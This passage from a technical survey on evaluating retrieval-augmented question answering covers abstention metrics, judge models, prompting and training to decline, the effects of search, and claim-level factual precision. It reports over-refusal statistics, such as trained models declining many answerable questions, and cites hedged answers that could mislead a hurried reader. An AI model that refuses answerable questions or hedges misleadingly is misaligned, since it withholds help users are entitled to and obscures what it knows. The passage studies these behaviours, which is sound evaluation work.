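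The justified share of declines is ua / (ua + (1 − u)o), where u is the unanswerable share of questions, a is the correct abstention rate and o is the over-abstention rate. To keep that share at 71% when u is 5%, the system would have to cut over-abstention from 10% to about 1.2%. Meanwhile, the error rate among its answers would fall from 26.3% to 13.3%, making them look better. An evaluator should therefore report a and o separately, and estimate u by having people label a random sample of real questions.

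LIT-RAGBench, by Itai and colleagues, tested 15 models in Japanese and English and shows how much over-abstention varies between them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the unanswerable questions (95.0% in Japanese and 96.7% in English), but it also declined more answerable ones than any other model, 8 of 54 in Japanese and 20 of the same 54 in English translation. GPT-5 scored 90.0% and 93.3% on the unanswerable questions and declined an average of 6.5% of the answerable ones. If 5% of questions were unanswerable, about 43% of GPT-5's declines would be justified, compared with 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

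A system can decline too many answerable questions and still fail to decline unanswerable ones. Llama 3.1 8B declined 21.3% of the answerable questions on average, but in Japanese it handled only 60.0% of the unanswerable ones correctly. Itai and colleagues gave the models all the evidence they needed, so a failed search can't explain the unnecessary refusals. Many of these refusals involved large tables that the researchers had split into pieces and shuffled. With 54 questions, a single response changes the rate by almost two points, so small differences between models mean little.

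### Deciding what counts as a decline

Counting the 50 premise denials as declines would raise the example system's correct abstention rate from 56.7% to 73.3%. They should not count, because a premise denial is a claim that the evidence doesn't support. For example, Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armour gives in Minecraft. One model, which had only older wiki pages, replied that the item did not exist and would give 0 points, but it does exist and gives 4.

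According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), whether a system is justified in answering "no" depends on how completely the source covers the question. A full staff list can show that someone doesn't work for a company, but three handbook passages can't show that contractors get no leave. Tests differ on this point. Muhamed and colleagues instruct models to report a premise as false even when the passages merely fail to support it, which can lead a model to give the kind of denial that Thakur and colleagues count as an error.

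Some responses decline and then answer anyway. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, call these hedges. They built a system of five cooperating agents, also called MARO, for questions about 245 Korean policy reports. They compared it with an ordinary retrieval system under strict instructions to refuse when the passages lacked the answer. Each system answered 100 questions three times, and the results of the first run are typical:

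| System | 10 unanswerable questions | 90 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| MARO | 0 refusals, 9 hedges, 1 answer | 0 refusals, 1 hedge, 89 answers |
| Ordinary system | 10 refusals | 18 refusals, 72 answers |

MARO's correct abstention rate is 90% if hedges count as declines and 0% if they count as answers. For example, when asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, MARO replied that the figure was not in the material, then gave the city's general bus subsidies for 2019 and 2020, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the answer.

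Such a hedge differs from a good partial answer, but a simple rule can't separate them. Khoeurn and colleagues counted a response as a clean refusal only if it contained a set phrase such as "cannot be confirmed" and was shorter than 400 characters, so a long but honest account of what is missing would count as a hedge. Someone has to read these responses and decide whether the extra material helps or misleads.

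The ordinary system's 18 refusals of answerable questions are also open to interpretation. The search had found at least one of the passages that the researchers marked as evidence in 8 of these cases, but it had found all of them in only one. The system as a whole withheld answers that its documents contained, but the model that wrote the refusals may have been right to decline given the incomplete passages it received. An evaluator should therefore score the search and the decision to decline separately.

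### Judge models and prompts

Reading every response is slow, so most evaluators use a judge model, with mixed results. Thakur and colleagues' judge classified each response as an abstention, a premise denial or an attempted answer, and it matched the majority verdict of three people on 96% of 70 responses. Most disagreements were over responses that abstained and then denied the premise. Khoeurn and colleagues' judge, which assessed refusal as part of a longer grading task, agreed with people in only 45 of 80 cases, while their phrase-matching rule agreed in 67.

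The judge's instructions can determine whether a response counts as a refusal. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) has its judge count a response as a refusal if it admits that its knowledge is limited, which would include many hedges. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) instead counts a hedged response as an answer if it supplies one. AbstentionBench's instructions, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces, include a label for whether the model should have abstained, and the judge may read a borderline response as matching that label. It is safer to hide the label, use separate categories for hedges and premise denials, and have people check a sample from each category.

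Test results also depend on the prompt. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) includes one that instructs the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and "False premise" to those with a wrong assumption. RefusalBench's prompt lists seven refusal codes, most with an example. These instructions alert the model to possible flaws, but a deployed system may not have them. They can also cause needless refusals. When Thakur and colleagues used RefusalBench's prompt on their own questions, models declined many that they could have answered. A company should therefore test its system with the prompt it will use in deployment.

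## Getting a system to decline, and what makes it stop declining

The easiest way to get a system to decline is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "If the passages do not contain the answer, say so." This needs no training or extra model calls, and it works well when the answer is simply missing.

### An instruction in the prompt

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested such an instruction on three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) with 1,000 questions from two standard sets. Each question came with five passages. In one version they supported the right answer, and in another they were on the right topic but lacked it. Without the instruction, the models answered up to 27% of the questions whose answer was missing, depending on the model and the question set. With it, they answered no more than 1%. (Every response had to include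 a field marked "answer" or "abstain", which probably reminded the models that they could decline.)

The instruction also made the models decline questions that they had the evidence to answer. Their answer rate on these fell from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers lost, 45.8% had been right and the rest wrong. Under the scoring rule with penalty c, withholding them raises the score if c is above about 0.85.

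A third version of the passages contained a falsehood. For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", Setiawan replaced Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's in a passage about Lynn, and put it among four passages that did not contain the answer. Given passages like these, the instructed models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the falsehood. Making the models first reason about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

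Setiawan counts every one of these answers as a failure, but the instruction was to decline if the passages lacked an answer, and they contained one. Nothing in the passages shows that Anne Archer is wrong. Catching the error takes a second source, and Setiawan tried the model's own memory. The system asked the model the question again without passages, and declined if a confident answer from memory disagreed with the first answer. With this check, the models answered only 13.3% of the questions with falsified passages, but also only 33.4% of those with good evidence. Setiawan offers the check as a diagnostic and advises against deploying it. It would be counterproductive in the handbook system, because the company's rules should override whatever the model learned in training about other companies.

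Prompts have a limited effect on larger models too. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Duke University gave six models a search tool and a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Warning the models that a question might be unanswerable raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined from 50.2% to 60.2%, and giving them examples of good refusals raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell only slightly, from 71.4% to 69.9% with the warning and 69.6% with the examples.

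A stricter prompt can make models decline far more answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues gave models one passage per question and RefusalBench's instruction to use nothing else. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt let them use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. Many of the extra refusals followed the instruction correctly, because for over half of the answerable questions the search had not returned the passage that the question came from.

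### A cut-off on search scores

A search scores every passage, so a system can decline whenever the best score falls below a set value. This takes almost no extra computation, because the scores already exist. It also appeals to designers in fields where mistakes are serious. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) argues that a tax system should decline when its evidence is weak, because confidently misreading the rules can do more harm than admitting doubt.

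But a search score measures how closely a passage matches the question, and a passage can match closely without answering it. When someone asks how much protection copper horse armour gives, the search finds pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, which match closely but don't give the number for copper. The three handbook passages about parental leave and contractors would also score well.

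Many systems make failed searches harder to detect when they merge keyword and semantic search. Thakur and colleagues used a common formula in which a passage gets 1/(60 + rank) points from each of the two rankings. A passage that comes first in both gets 2/61, or about 0.033, whether it answers the question or is only the least bad match in the collection. A cut-off on the merged score therefore can't detect a failed search, so the system has to apply the cut-off to the scores from before the merge.

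Thakur and colleagues did not test a cut-off, so the argument against using one rests mainly on how the scores work. That argument is consistent with Do Rosario and colleagues' test of commercial products, in which nearly all the wrong answers from two of the products came with retrieved text. A cut-off is probably most useful for questions unrelated to the collection, such as a question about football put to a tax system.

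### Checking for sufficient context

A better check is whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a question and a set of passages as having sufficient context if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in the passages.

The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a live system can apply it. A "plausible" answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so the passage about Anne Archer counts as sufficient.

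The check allows reasoning over several facts but no guessing at missing links. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France. All three handbook passages are relevant to the question about contractors, but they are insufficient to answer it.

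Joren and colleagues automated the check with a language model. The model receives the definition, one worked example, the question and the passages, and labels the passages sufficient or insufficient. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human label 93.0% of the time with the worked example and 87.0% without it. Because the sample is small, the 93.0% figure has a margin of error of about five points either way.

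A smaller and cheaper rater, FLAMe, scored 87.8%. It reads long texts in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole text sufficient if any piece is sufficient alone, so it could miss an answer that needs facts from different pieces.

The rater found insufficient context surprisingly often. In Musique, a test that requires combining several facts, 55.4% of the sampled questions lacked sufficient context, even though they came from the part labelled answerable. When the context was insufficient, the leading models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. But they also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases, sometimes on questions they got wrong without any passages, so a partial passage can evidently help a model use what it already knows. A system that declined whenever the rater found the context insufficient would lose all these correct answers. That is acceptable if the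 policy allows answers only from documents, but a substantial loss if it also allows answers from memory.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. With one search, the 27 models that Thakur and colleagues tested in 2026 declined from 13.0% to 87.7% of the unanswerable questions. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how often it declined.

Later work also strengthens the case for checking the evidence before the model writes. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, compared this with methods that judge a finished answer. They used questions about fabricated news, which no model could know from training. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, four methods that judge the answer scored 0.503 to 0.520 at ranking the sufficient set higher, where guessing scores 0.5. A made-up answer can evidently look as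 good as a supported one. These methods must also wait for the answer, which took a median of 150 to 855 milliseconds for up to 24 tokens on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. But a check before writing runs on every question, including those with good evidence, so Chen and colleagues require it to take far less time than generating the answer.

### Adding the model's confidence

The rater judges whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question, while the model's confidence also reflects what it learned in training. If the model is confident but the passages are insufficient, its answer probably comes from memory. A system that must answer only from the documents should then decline, but one that may use memory can still answer.

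Joren and colleagues combined the two signals in a small separate model, which uses the main model's confidence and the sufficiency label to decide whether the system answers. The designer can make it stricter or more lenient. It works with any main model, including those whose inner workings are secret, and gets its label from the FLAMe rater, which takes less computing power. The share of right answers among answered questions rose by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, and the sufficiency label helped for most answer rates. This gain doesn't count the right answers that the system withheld, so a designer should look at it together with the answer rate.

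The method depends on a model's confidence predicting whether its answer is correct. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* One of their measures of confidence was how often a model gave its most common answer when asked the same question 16 times. They compared confidence with correctness using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower score is better.

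| Passages given to the model | English questions | Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Confidence was a good guide when a passage contained the answer but a much worse one when none did, which is when a system deciding whether to decline needs it most.

Comparing the model's confidence with and without passages helps a system decide when to decline. Zhou and colleagues first used the two values to judge whether the model knew the answer from memory or had gained it from the passages, and applied a cut-off for declining only if neither seemed true. In a test with ten irrelevant passages per question, an ordinary model with a single cut-off on confidence refused 77.0% of the questions it could have answered from memory. The two-step method reduced this to 28.2% and raised the share of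 responses that were either right answers or proper refusals from 43.7% to 52.3%. However, it needs 32 answers per question, 16 for each confidence value. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of asking twice and declining if the answers differ uses the same idea but needs only two.

### Training a model to decline

A developer can also train the model itself. In a method called R-tuning, the developer finds questions that the model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. Using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues compared R-tuning with training in which every question came with irrelevant passages. In the second kind of training, the model learned to give the right answer if it already knew it and to decline otherwise.

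| Model | Refused questions it could answer from memory (ten irrelevant passages) | Right answers and proper refusals (ten irrelevant passages) | Right answers and proper refusals (one useful passage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 35.5% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Trained with irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 62.0% | 78.7% |

R-tuning nearly doubled unnecessary refusals, while training with irrelevant passages reduced them. The refusals counted as unnecessary here would be correct under a documents-only policy. Both methods made results worse when a useful passage was present, apparently because the models had learned to decline questions they couldn't answer from memory, even when the passage answered them.

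Training a model to refuse well also didn't guarantee that its confidence matched its accuracy. Two other versions, whose training included useful passages but no refusals, never refused a question in this test, yet they were slightly better calibrated than the model that refused best when the passages were irrelevant. A developer who plans to use a confidence cut-off therefore has to check calibration separately.

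Thakur and colleagues tested two published methods on their Minecraft questions. Trust-Align trains a model on comparisons between better and worse responses to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise decline. Abstain-R1 uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, to teach a model to reply "I don't know" and name the missing information. Thakur and colleagues also tried Abstain-R1's own prompt on the untrained model.

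| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | not reported |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

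All three trained models declined far more unanswerable questions, but also more answerable ones. Trust-Align was poor at choosing which questions to decline. The 3B version declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions, and the untrained model scored 43.2% on those 395, not far below its overall 49.1%. The test is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because it also accepts answers that a model gives from memory. But the search missed the passage a question was based on in only 9% of cases, about 63 questions, so the prompt contained that passage for at least 330 of the questions Trust-Align declined.

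Abstain-R1 did better. It attempted about a quarter fewer questions than the untrained model but lost only 4.2 points of accuracy, so it mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. At a penalty of c = 1, the untrained 3B model would score about 1 point per 100 answerable questions, Trust-Align 3B about 2, and Abstain-R1 about 17. But the prompt alone accounts for 40 points of the 52-point rise in the share of unanswerable questions that Abstain-R1 declined, so it is worth trying before this kind of training.

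Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training moves a model along the usual trade-off between answering and declining without improving the trade-off. An ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones, slightly better than Abstain-R1. Joren and colleagues found something similar with Llama and Mistral models, where training on sufficiency could produce more refusals but fewer right answers.

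### What the first search does

How often a system declines also depends on parts of the pipeline that aren't designed to control declining. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models under three search conditions. They ran 13 of the models with reasoning both on and off, which made 40 configurations. The table counts declines separately from premise denials, which are unsupported claims that something in the question does not exist.

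| Condition | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: premise denied | Unanswerable: answered | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds | 46.4% | 17.5% | 36.1% | 69.3% |

The first search more than tripled the rate of correct declines and raised it significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations. Without passages, Llama 3.3 70B invented a value of 8 points for copper horse armour, but after a search it declined. A list of every other kind of horse armour probably makes it easier to notice that copper is missing.

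Xie and colleagues found the opposite. Their test, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones have answers that nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or are underspecified ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Nine models answered once from memory and once with a search tool. Search raised their accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the reported share of unanswerable questions they declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. This is a fall of 7.0 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative fall of 12.8%.

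The usual fall is smaller than that. The nine scores without search in the paper's results average 53.6%, not 54.7%, so the average fall is 5.9 points. More than half of it comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, though one of them, Kimi-K2, rose slightly. The disagreement is therefore between a large rise in one study and a small fall in the other.

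### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts as an abstention. Xie and colleagues' judge model counts a correction of the question's premise, while Thakur and colleagues exclude premise denials. If they included them, their abstention rates would be 49.5% without search, 70.2% with one search and 63.9% with further rounds. The rate without search would then be close to Xie and colleagues' 53.6%. The first search would still raise the rate, but by 21 points instead of 39, so the difference in counting can't explain why the two studies found opposite effects.

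The prompts could matter more for one study than for the other. Thakur and colleagues told the models to refuse when they lacked the answer, both with and without search, so having an instruction to refuse can't explain the large rise in refusals. But the wording of the required refusal differed. It had to begin "I do not know the answer" without search and "The provided context does not contain the answer" with search. A model might produce the second more readily, though nobody tested this.

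In Xie and colleagues' study, the warning about unanswerable questions raised the rate of declining by 10 points in six models, while search had lowered it by only about 2 points in the same models. A different prompt could therefore have hidden or reversed the fall seen with search. The study has no result for the warning without search, so it doesn't show whether search still lowers the rate when the prompt includes the warning.

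The difference in direction most likely comes from the kind of question. Nothing about the question on copper horse armour looks wrong, so a model can discover the gap only by looking at the documents. A model can tell from the 2030 World Cup question alone that it has no answer yet. Searching can't make that any clearer, but it can return a passage that looks like an answer. When Xie and colleagues asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?", Llama 3.2 3B without search asked which shooting the user meant. With search, it found a report of the 2004 shooting at a nightclub in Columbus, Ohio, and named the guitarist "Dimebag" Darrell Abbott and his band.

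The results by category support this explanation. With Hermes3-3B excluded, search lowered the rate of declining from 27.1% to 23.2% on underspecified questions and from 67.8% to 64.1% on false premises. It made almost no difference on questions whose answer nobody knows (63.1% and 63.5%). Search seems to do the most harm when it can supply one ready-made interpretation of a faulty question. But neither study gave the same system both kinds of question, which would test the explanation directly.

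Xie and colleagues' result was probably also smaller because they let the model choose whether to search, whereas Thakur and colleagues always ran the search. Six of Xie and colleagues' models averaged only 0.62 searches per question on the questions they handled correctly, so many responses in the "with search" condition must have involved no search.

The question about contractors' leave resembles the Minecraft questions, because only the documents can show that the figure is missing. A first search should therefore help a company help desk decline when it needs to. It may not always help a public assistant, which receives both kinds of question.

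### More searching after the first round

In both studies, further searching tended to reduce declining. In Thakur and colleagues' repeated-search method, the model receives five passages and judges whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it writes up to five follow-up queries, and it can do this twice before answering. Compared with a single search, this significantly lowered correct declining in 30 of the 40 configurations and significantly raised it in none. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point.

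One question was about the varieties of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that Minecraft's makers added after the date of the document collection. Answering from memory, GPT-OSS 120B invented three varieties, when there are twelve. After one search, it correctly declined to answer. Further searches found no new evidence about the Sulfur Cube, but they did find the page on an older creature, the Magma Cube. The model then treated the two as the same and answered with three sizes.

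The number of passages explains at least part of the effect. Across 11 models, the average rate of correct declines was 56.8% with five passages and 51.7% with ten, both from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated search. Repeated search can collect up to 15 passages, so these figures don't show how much of the remaining fall comes from the follow-up queries. The model also had to judge whether the passages were sufficient, and wasn't reminded at that step that it could decline.

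More passages bring diminishing returns. A separate test of eight models gives these averages:

| Passages from one search | Unanswerable questions declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% |

Going from one retrieved passage to five lowers correct declining by 6 points and raises accuracy by almost 16, which is clearly worthwhile for most systems. Going from five to ten lowers correct declining by another 2.5 points and raises accuracy by 1.8, so whether to add those passages depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

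Improvements to search can have a similar effect. Across 12 models, query rewriting and reranking together lowered the average rate of correct declines from 54.7% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. The rate of correct declines fell in all 12 models, although few of the individual drops were statistically significant. Plain keyword search had the highest rate of correct declines, 59.4%, but the lowest accuracy, about 66%. A team that upgrades its search and measures only accuracy would probably miss the drop in correct declines.

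Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its rate of correct declines fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at a limit of about seven searches. The number of tokens used per correct response rose from 722 to 9,120, counting each search as 500 tokens. This result comes from only one model, but the model used its own built-in search tool, so the pattern isn't limited to Thakur and colleagues' way of repeating searches.

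Most document collections help explain the pattern, because people write down what they know and seldom record that something is unknown. For unanswerable questions, Xie and colleagues found that only 13% to 22% of retrieved passages gave any sign that the question had no answer. The six models declined 89% to 99% of the time when all the passages gave such a sign, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. Questions in the first group may also be more obviously faulty, so the passages may not account for the whole difference. Adding ten artificial pages per question that explained why the information was unavailable raised the rate of declining by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked those pages too low.

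Earlier questions in a conversation can have a similar influence. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, Xie and colleagues put up to eight other questions before the one they scored. The model declined the last question less often when the earlier ones were answerable, and about as often or slightly more often when they were unanswerable.

A designer could run a separate sufficiency check after the last round of searching to determine whether the passages cover the exact thing named in the question. That should catch the swap of the Magma Cube for the Sulfur Cube, but neither study tested it.

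### Reasoning before the answer

Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Thakur and colleagues compared 13 models with this feature on and off. Without search, reasoning lowered correct declining by an average of 14 points. Just over half of the lost declines became premise denials, and the rest became attempted answers. If premise denials count as declines, reasoning has no clear effect (an average rise of 1.9 points). Reasoning seems to have made the models more willing to conclude that an unfamiliar item does not exist.

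With one search, the average change was close to zero because six Qwen3 models declined 11.6 points more on average with reasoning, while the other seven models declined 11.6 points less. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of those seven, reasoning lowered the rate of correct declines from 87.7% to 73.7% but raised the share of answerable questions it attempted from 78.7% to 96.0%. Some of its refusals without reasoning were mistakes. When asked which creature frightens cave spiders, it replied that the context did not contain the answer, although the answer, armadillos, was in the top passage.

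Xie and colleagues found that raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed its rate of correct declining, which fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, but nearly tripled the cost per correct response. The effect of switching reasoning on differs so much between models that a company changing the reasoning setting should repeat its abstention test, including the answerable questions.

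## How the number of errors grows with the length of an answer

Each sentence a system adds to an answer may help the reader, but it may also be wrong. A one-sentence answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, while an answer of a few paragraphs tends to mix true and false statements. Researchers therefore split long answers into claims, check each claim against a reference, and report the share that the reference supports, which they call factual precision.

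### Checking an answer claim by claim

FActScore, from 2023, made the method popular. It has a language model split a biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and compares each one with a Wikipedia page. SAFE, from 2024, runs Google searches instead, five per claim by default. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, combined the two in a checker called BAFE, which works in four steps:

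1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A second model compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page supports the claim, the check ends there.
3. A third model rewrites each remaining claim so that it makes sense alone, and turns it into a single Google query.
4. A model compares the claim with the titles and extracts of the top five results. A claim that fails here too counts as an error.

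One biography of a Brazilian actor included the claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. BAFE's search returned the film's Wikipedia page, which confirms the number. SAFE's five searches kept returning the same extract, "75 wins & 50 nominations", and SAFE marked the true claim as false.

Zhao and colleagues compared the three checkers with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims:

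| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

All three people agreed on 685 of the claims. Many of their disagreements on the rest were about interpretation, such as whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt" by defending it against invaders.

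Evaluations of retrieval-grounded systems usually check claims against the passages that the model received. Levy and colleagues, for example, have GPT-5.1 split each answer into claims and look for each one in the retrieved text. This measures whether the passages support a claim, whereas BAFE is meant to measure whether the claim is true.

### What goes wrong in the splitting and checking

A claim can lose its context when a model extracts it from a paragraph. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example "They acquired the company in 2022", which nobody can check without knowing who bought what. A missing condition is harder to notice. For example, a model might change the rule "Employees with at least twelve months of service receive 60 working days" by shortening it to "Employees receive 60 working days".

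Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua* that keeping all the context in one claim causes a different problem. Their example is the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If only the year is wrong, a checker that treats the sentence as one claim gives it a score of zero. Their method separates the core statement from its two qualifiers and would give it two thirds. The way of splitting changes the precision score, but the answer contains an error under either method.

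Trivial claims inflate an answer's precision score. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* warns against splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists", both of which would pass any check. If two of an answer's ten real claims are wrong, its precision is 80%, but adding ten trivial claims would raise it to 90%. Repeated claims can also distort the count. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence says that Ronaldo won two trophies with the club Corinthians, and a splitter may extract two copies of the claim that he played there.

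A reference can also lack a true fact. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because it appears on the film's Wikipedia page and not on Flaherty's. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of FActScore's disagreement with people to such gaps.

Splitting an answer into claims is fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense on their own. But the score for any single answer is still rough. Liu and colleagues tested three checkers with five language models on 157 biographies, and even the best combination differed from the human score by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Such checkers are better at comparing averages over many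 answers than at grading one.

### Three quantities that behave differently

Factual precision is easy to confuse with the number of errors in an answer and with the chance that an answer has none. Suppose every claim has the same chance of being right and errors are independent. An answer with n claims and precision p then has n(1 − p) errors on average, and no errors with probability pⁿ.

| Claims in the answer | Average errors at 95% precision | Chance of no error at 95% | Chance of no error at 99% |
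|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 55% |

Precision is the same down each column, but at 95% precision the 60-claim answer has twelve times as many errors as the 5-claim answer and almost always contains at least one. To match the 5-claim answer's 77% chance of having no errors, the 60-claim answer would need a precision of about 99.6%.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an error rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web browsing in five subject areas, including law and finance. If that rate is per claim, a report with 60 claims could still have a nearly one in two chance of containing an error.

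Some subjects are easier than others, so errors are not fully independent, and error-free answers are more common than the formula predicts. If half of all answers had a precision of 100% and the other half 90%, the average would still be 95%, but half of the answers with 60 claims would contain no errors, compared with 5% in the table. The average number of errors would still be three. A designer who wants to know how often answers are error-free therefore has to count those answers, because the figure can't be calculated from average precision.

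OpenAI reports precision and errors per answer separately. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), covers four models that could search the web:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
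| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A slightly smaller share of o3's claims are wrong than of GPT-4o's, but a larger share of its answers contain a major error. This may be because o3 made about one more claim per answer. The figures in the second column would be much higher if they included minor errors. At about 7.5 claims per answer, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers would contain at least one wrong claim if errors were independent.

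Some tests of retrieval systems report only errors per answer. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), for example, uses the share of answers that contain unsupported claims. A system can improve this score just by writing less, so the score is hard to interpret without the number of claims per answer. None of these measures penalises an answer for omitting important information, but nugget recall does.

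### Long answers and wrong answers

Answers with errors tend to be longer. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers about financial documents, with both answers in a pair responding to the same question and text. The unsupported answers averaged 76.5 words and the supported ones 35.0. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that describe chest X-rays, answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters and answers without them 402. Errors appeared in 97.3% of the longest fifth of answers and 59.1% of the shortest fifth. The rate for the shortest fifth was that high largely because one weak model wrote very short answers.

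A longer answer has more opportunities for error even if precision never changes, and hard questions may produce both longer answers and more mistakes. These figures therefore can't show that writing more makes a model less accurate. Separating these explanations requires varying the length while holding everything else constant.

### Zhao and colleagues' experiment

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, with an instruction to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In a second test, on 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

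The four-point fall in precision means the share of wrong claims in the biographies rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has almost nine times as many errors as a 100-word one. Length alone accounts for a factor of five, and lower precision for a factor of about 1.7. If the first 100 words are as accurate as a 100-word biography, the other 400 have a precision of about 89.5%.

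Zhao and colleagues then tested three possible causes. Early mistakes might lead to later ones. The model might become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. Or it might run out of facts it can recall reliably and continue with less reliable ones.

**Early mistakes.** They first looked at whether errors came in runs. A claim was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no clear link with claims further on. They then falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue. This lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, as intended, but evidently didn't make the rest much less accurate. The precision of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and that of everything after the first sentence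 rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

The length of the preceding text barely affected precision. The model wrote a section of 100 to about 400 words on a person's early life, then a 200-word section on their career. As the first section got longer, precision in the career section went from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section was about personal life instead, precision in the career section went from 92.5% to 92.8%.

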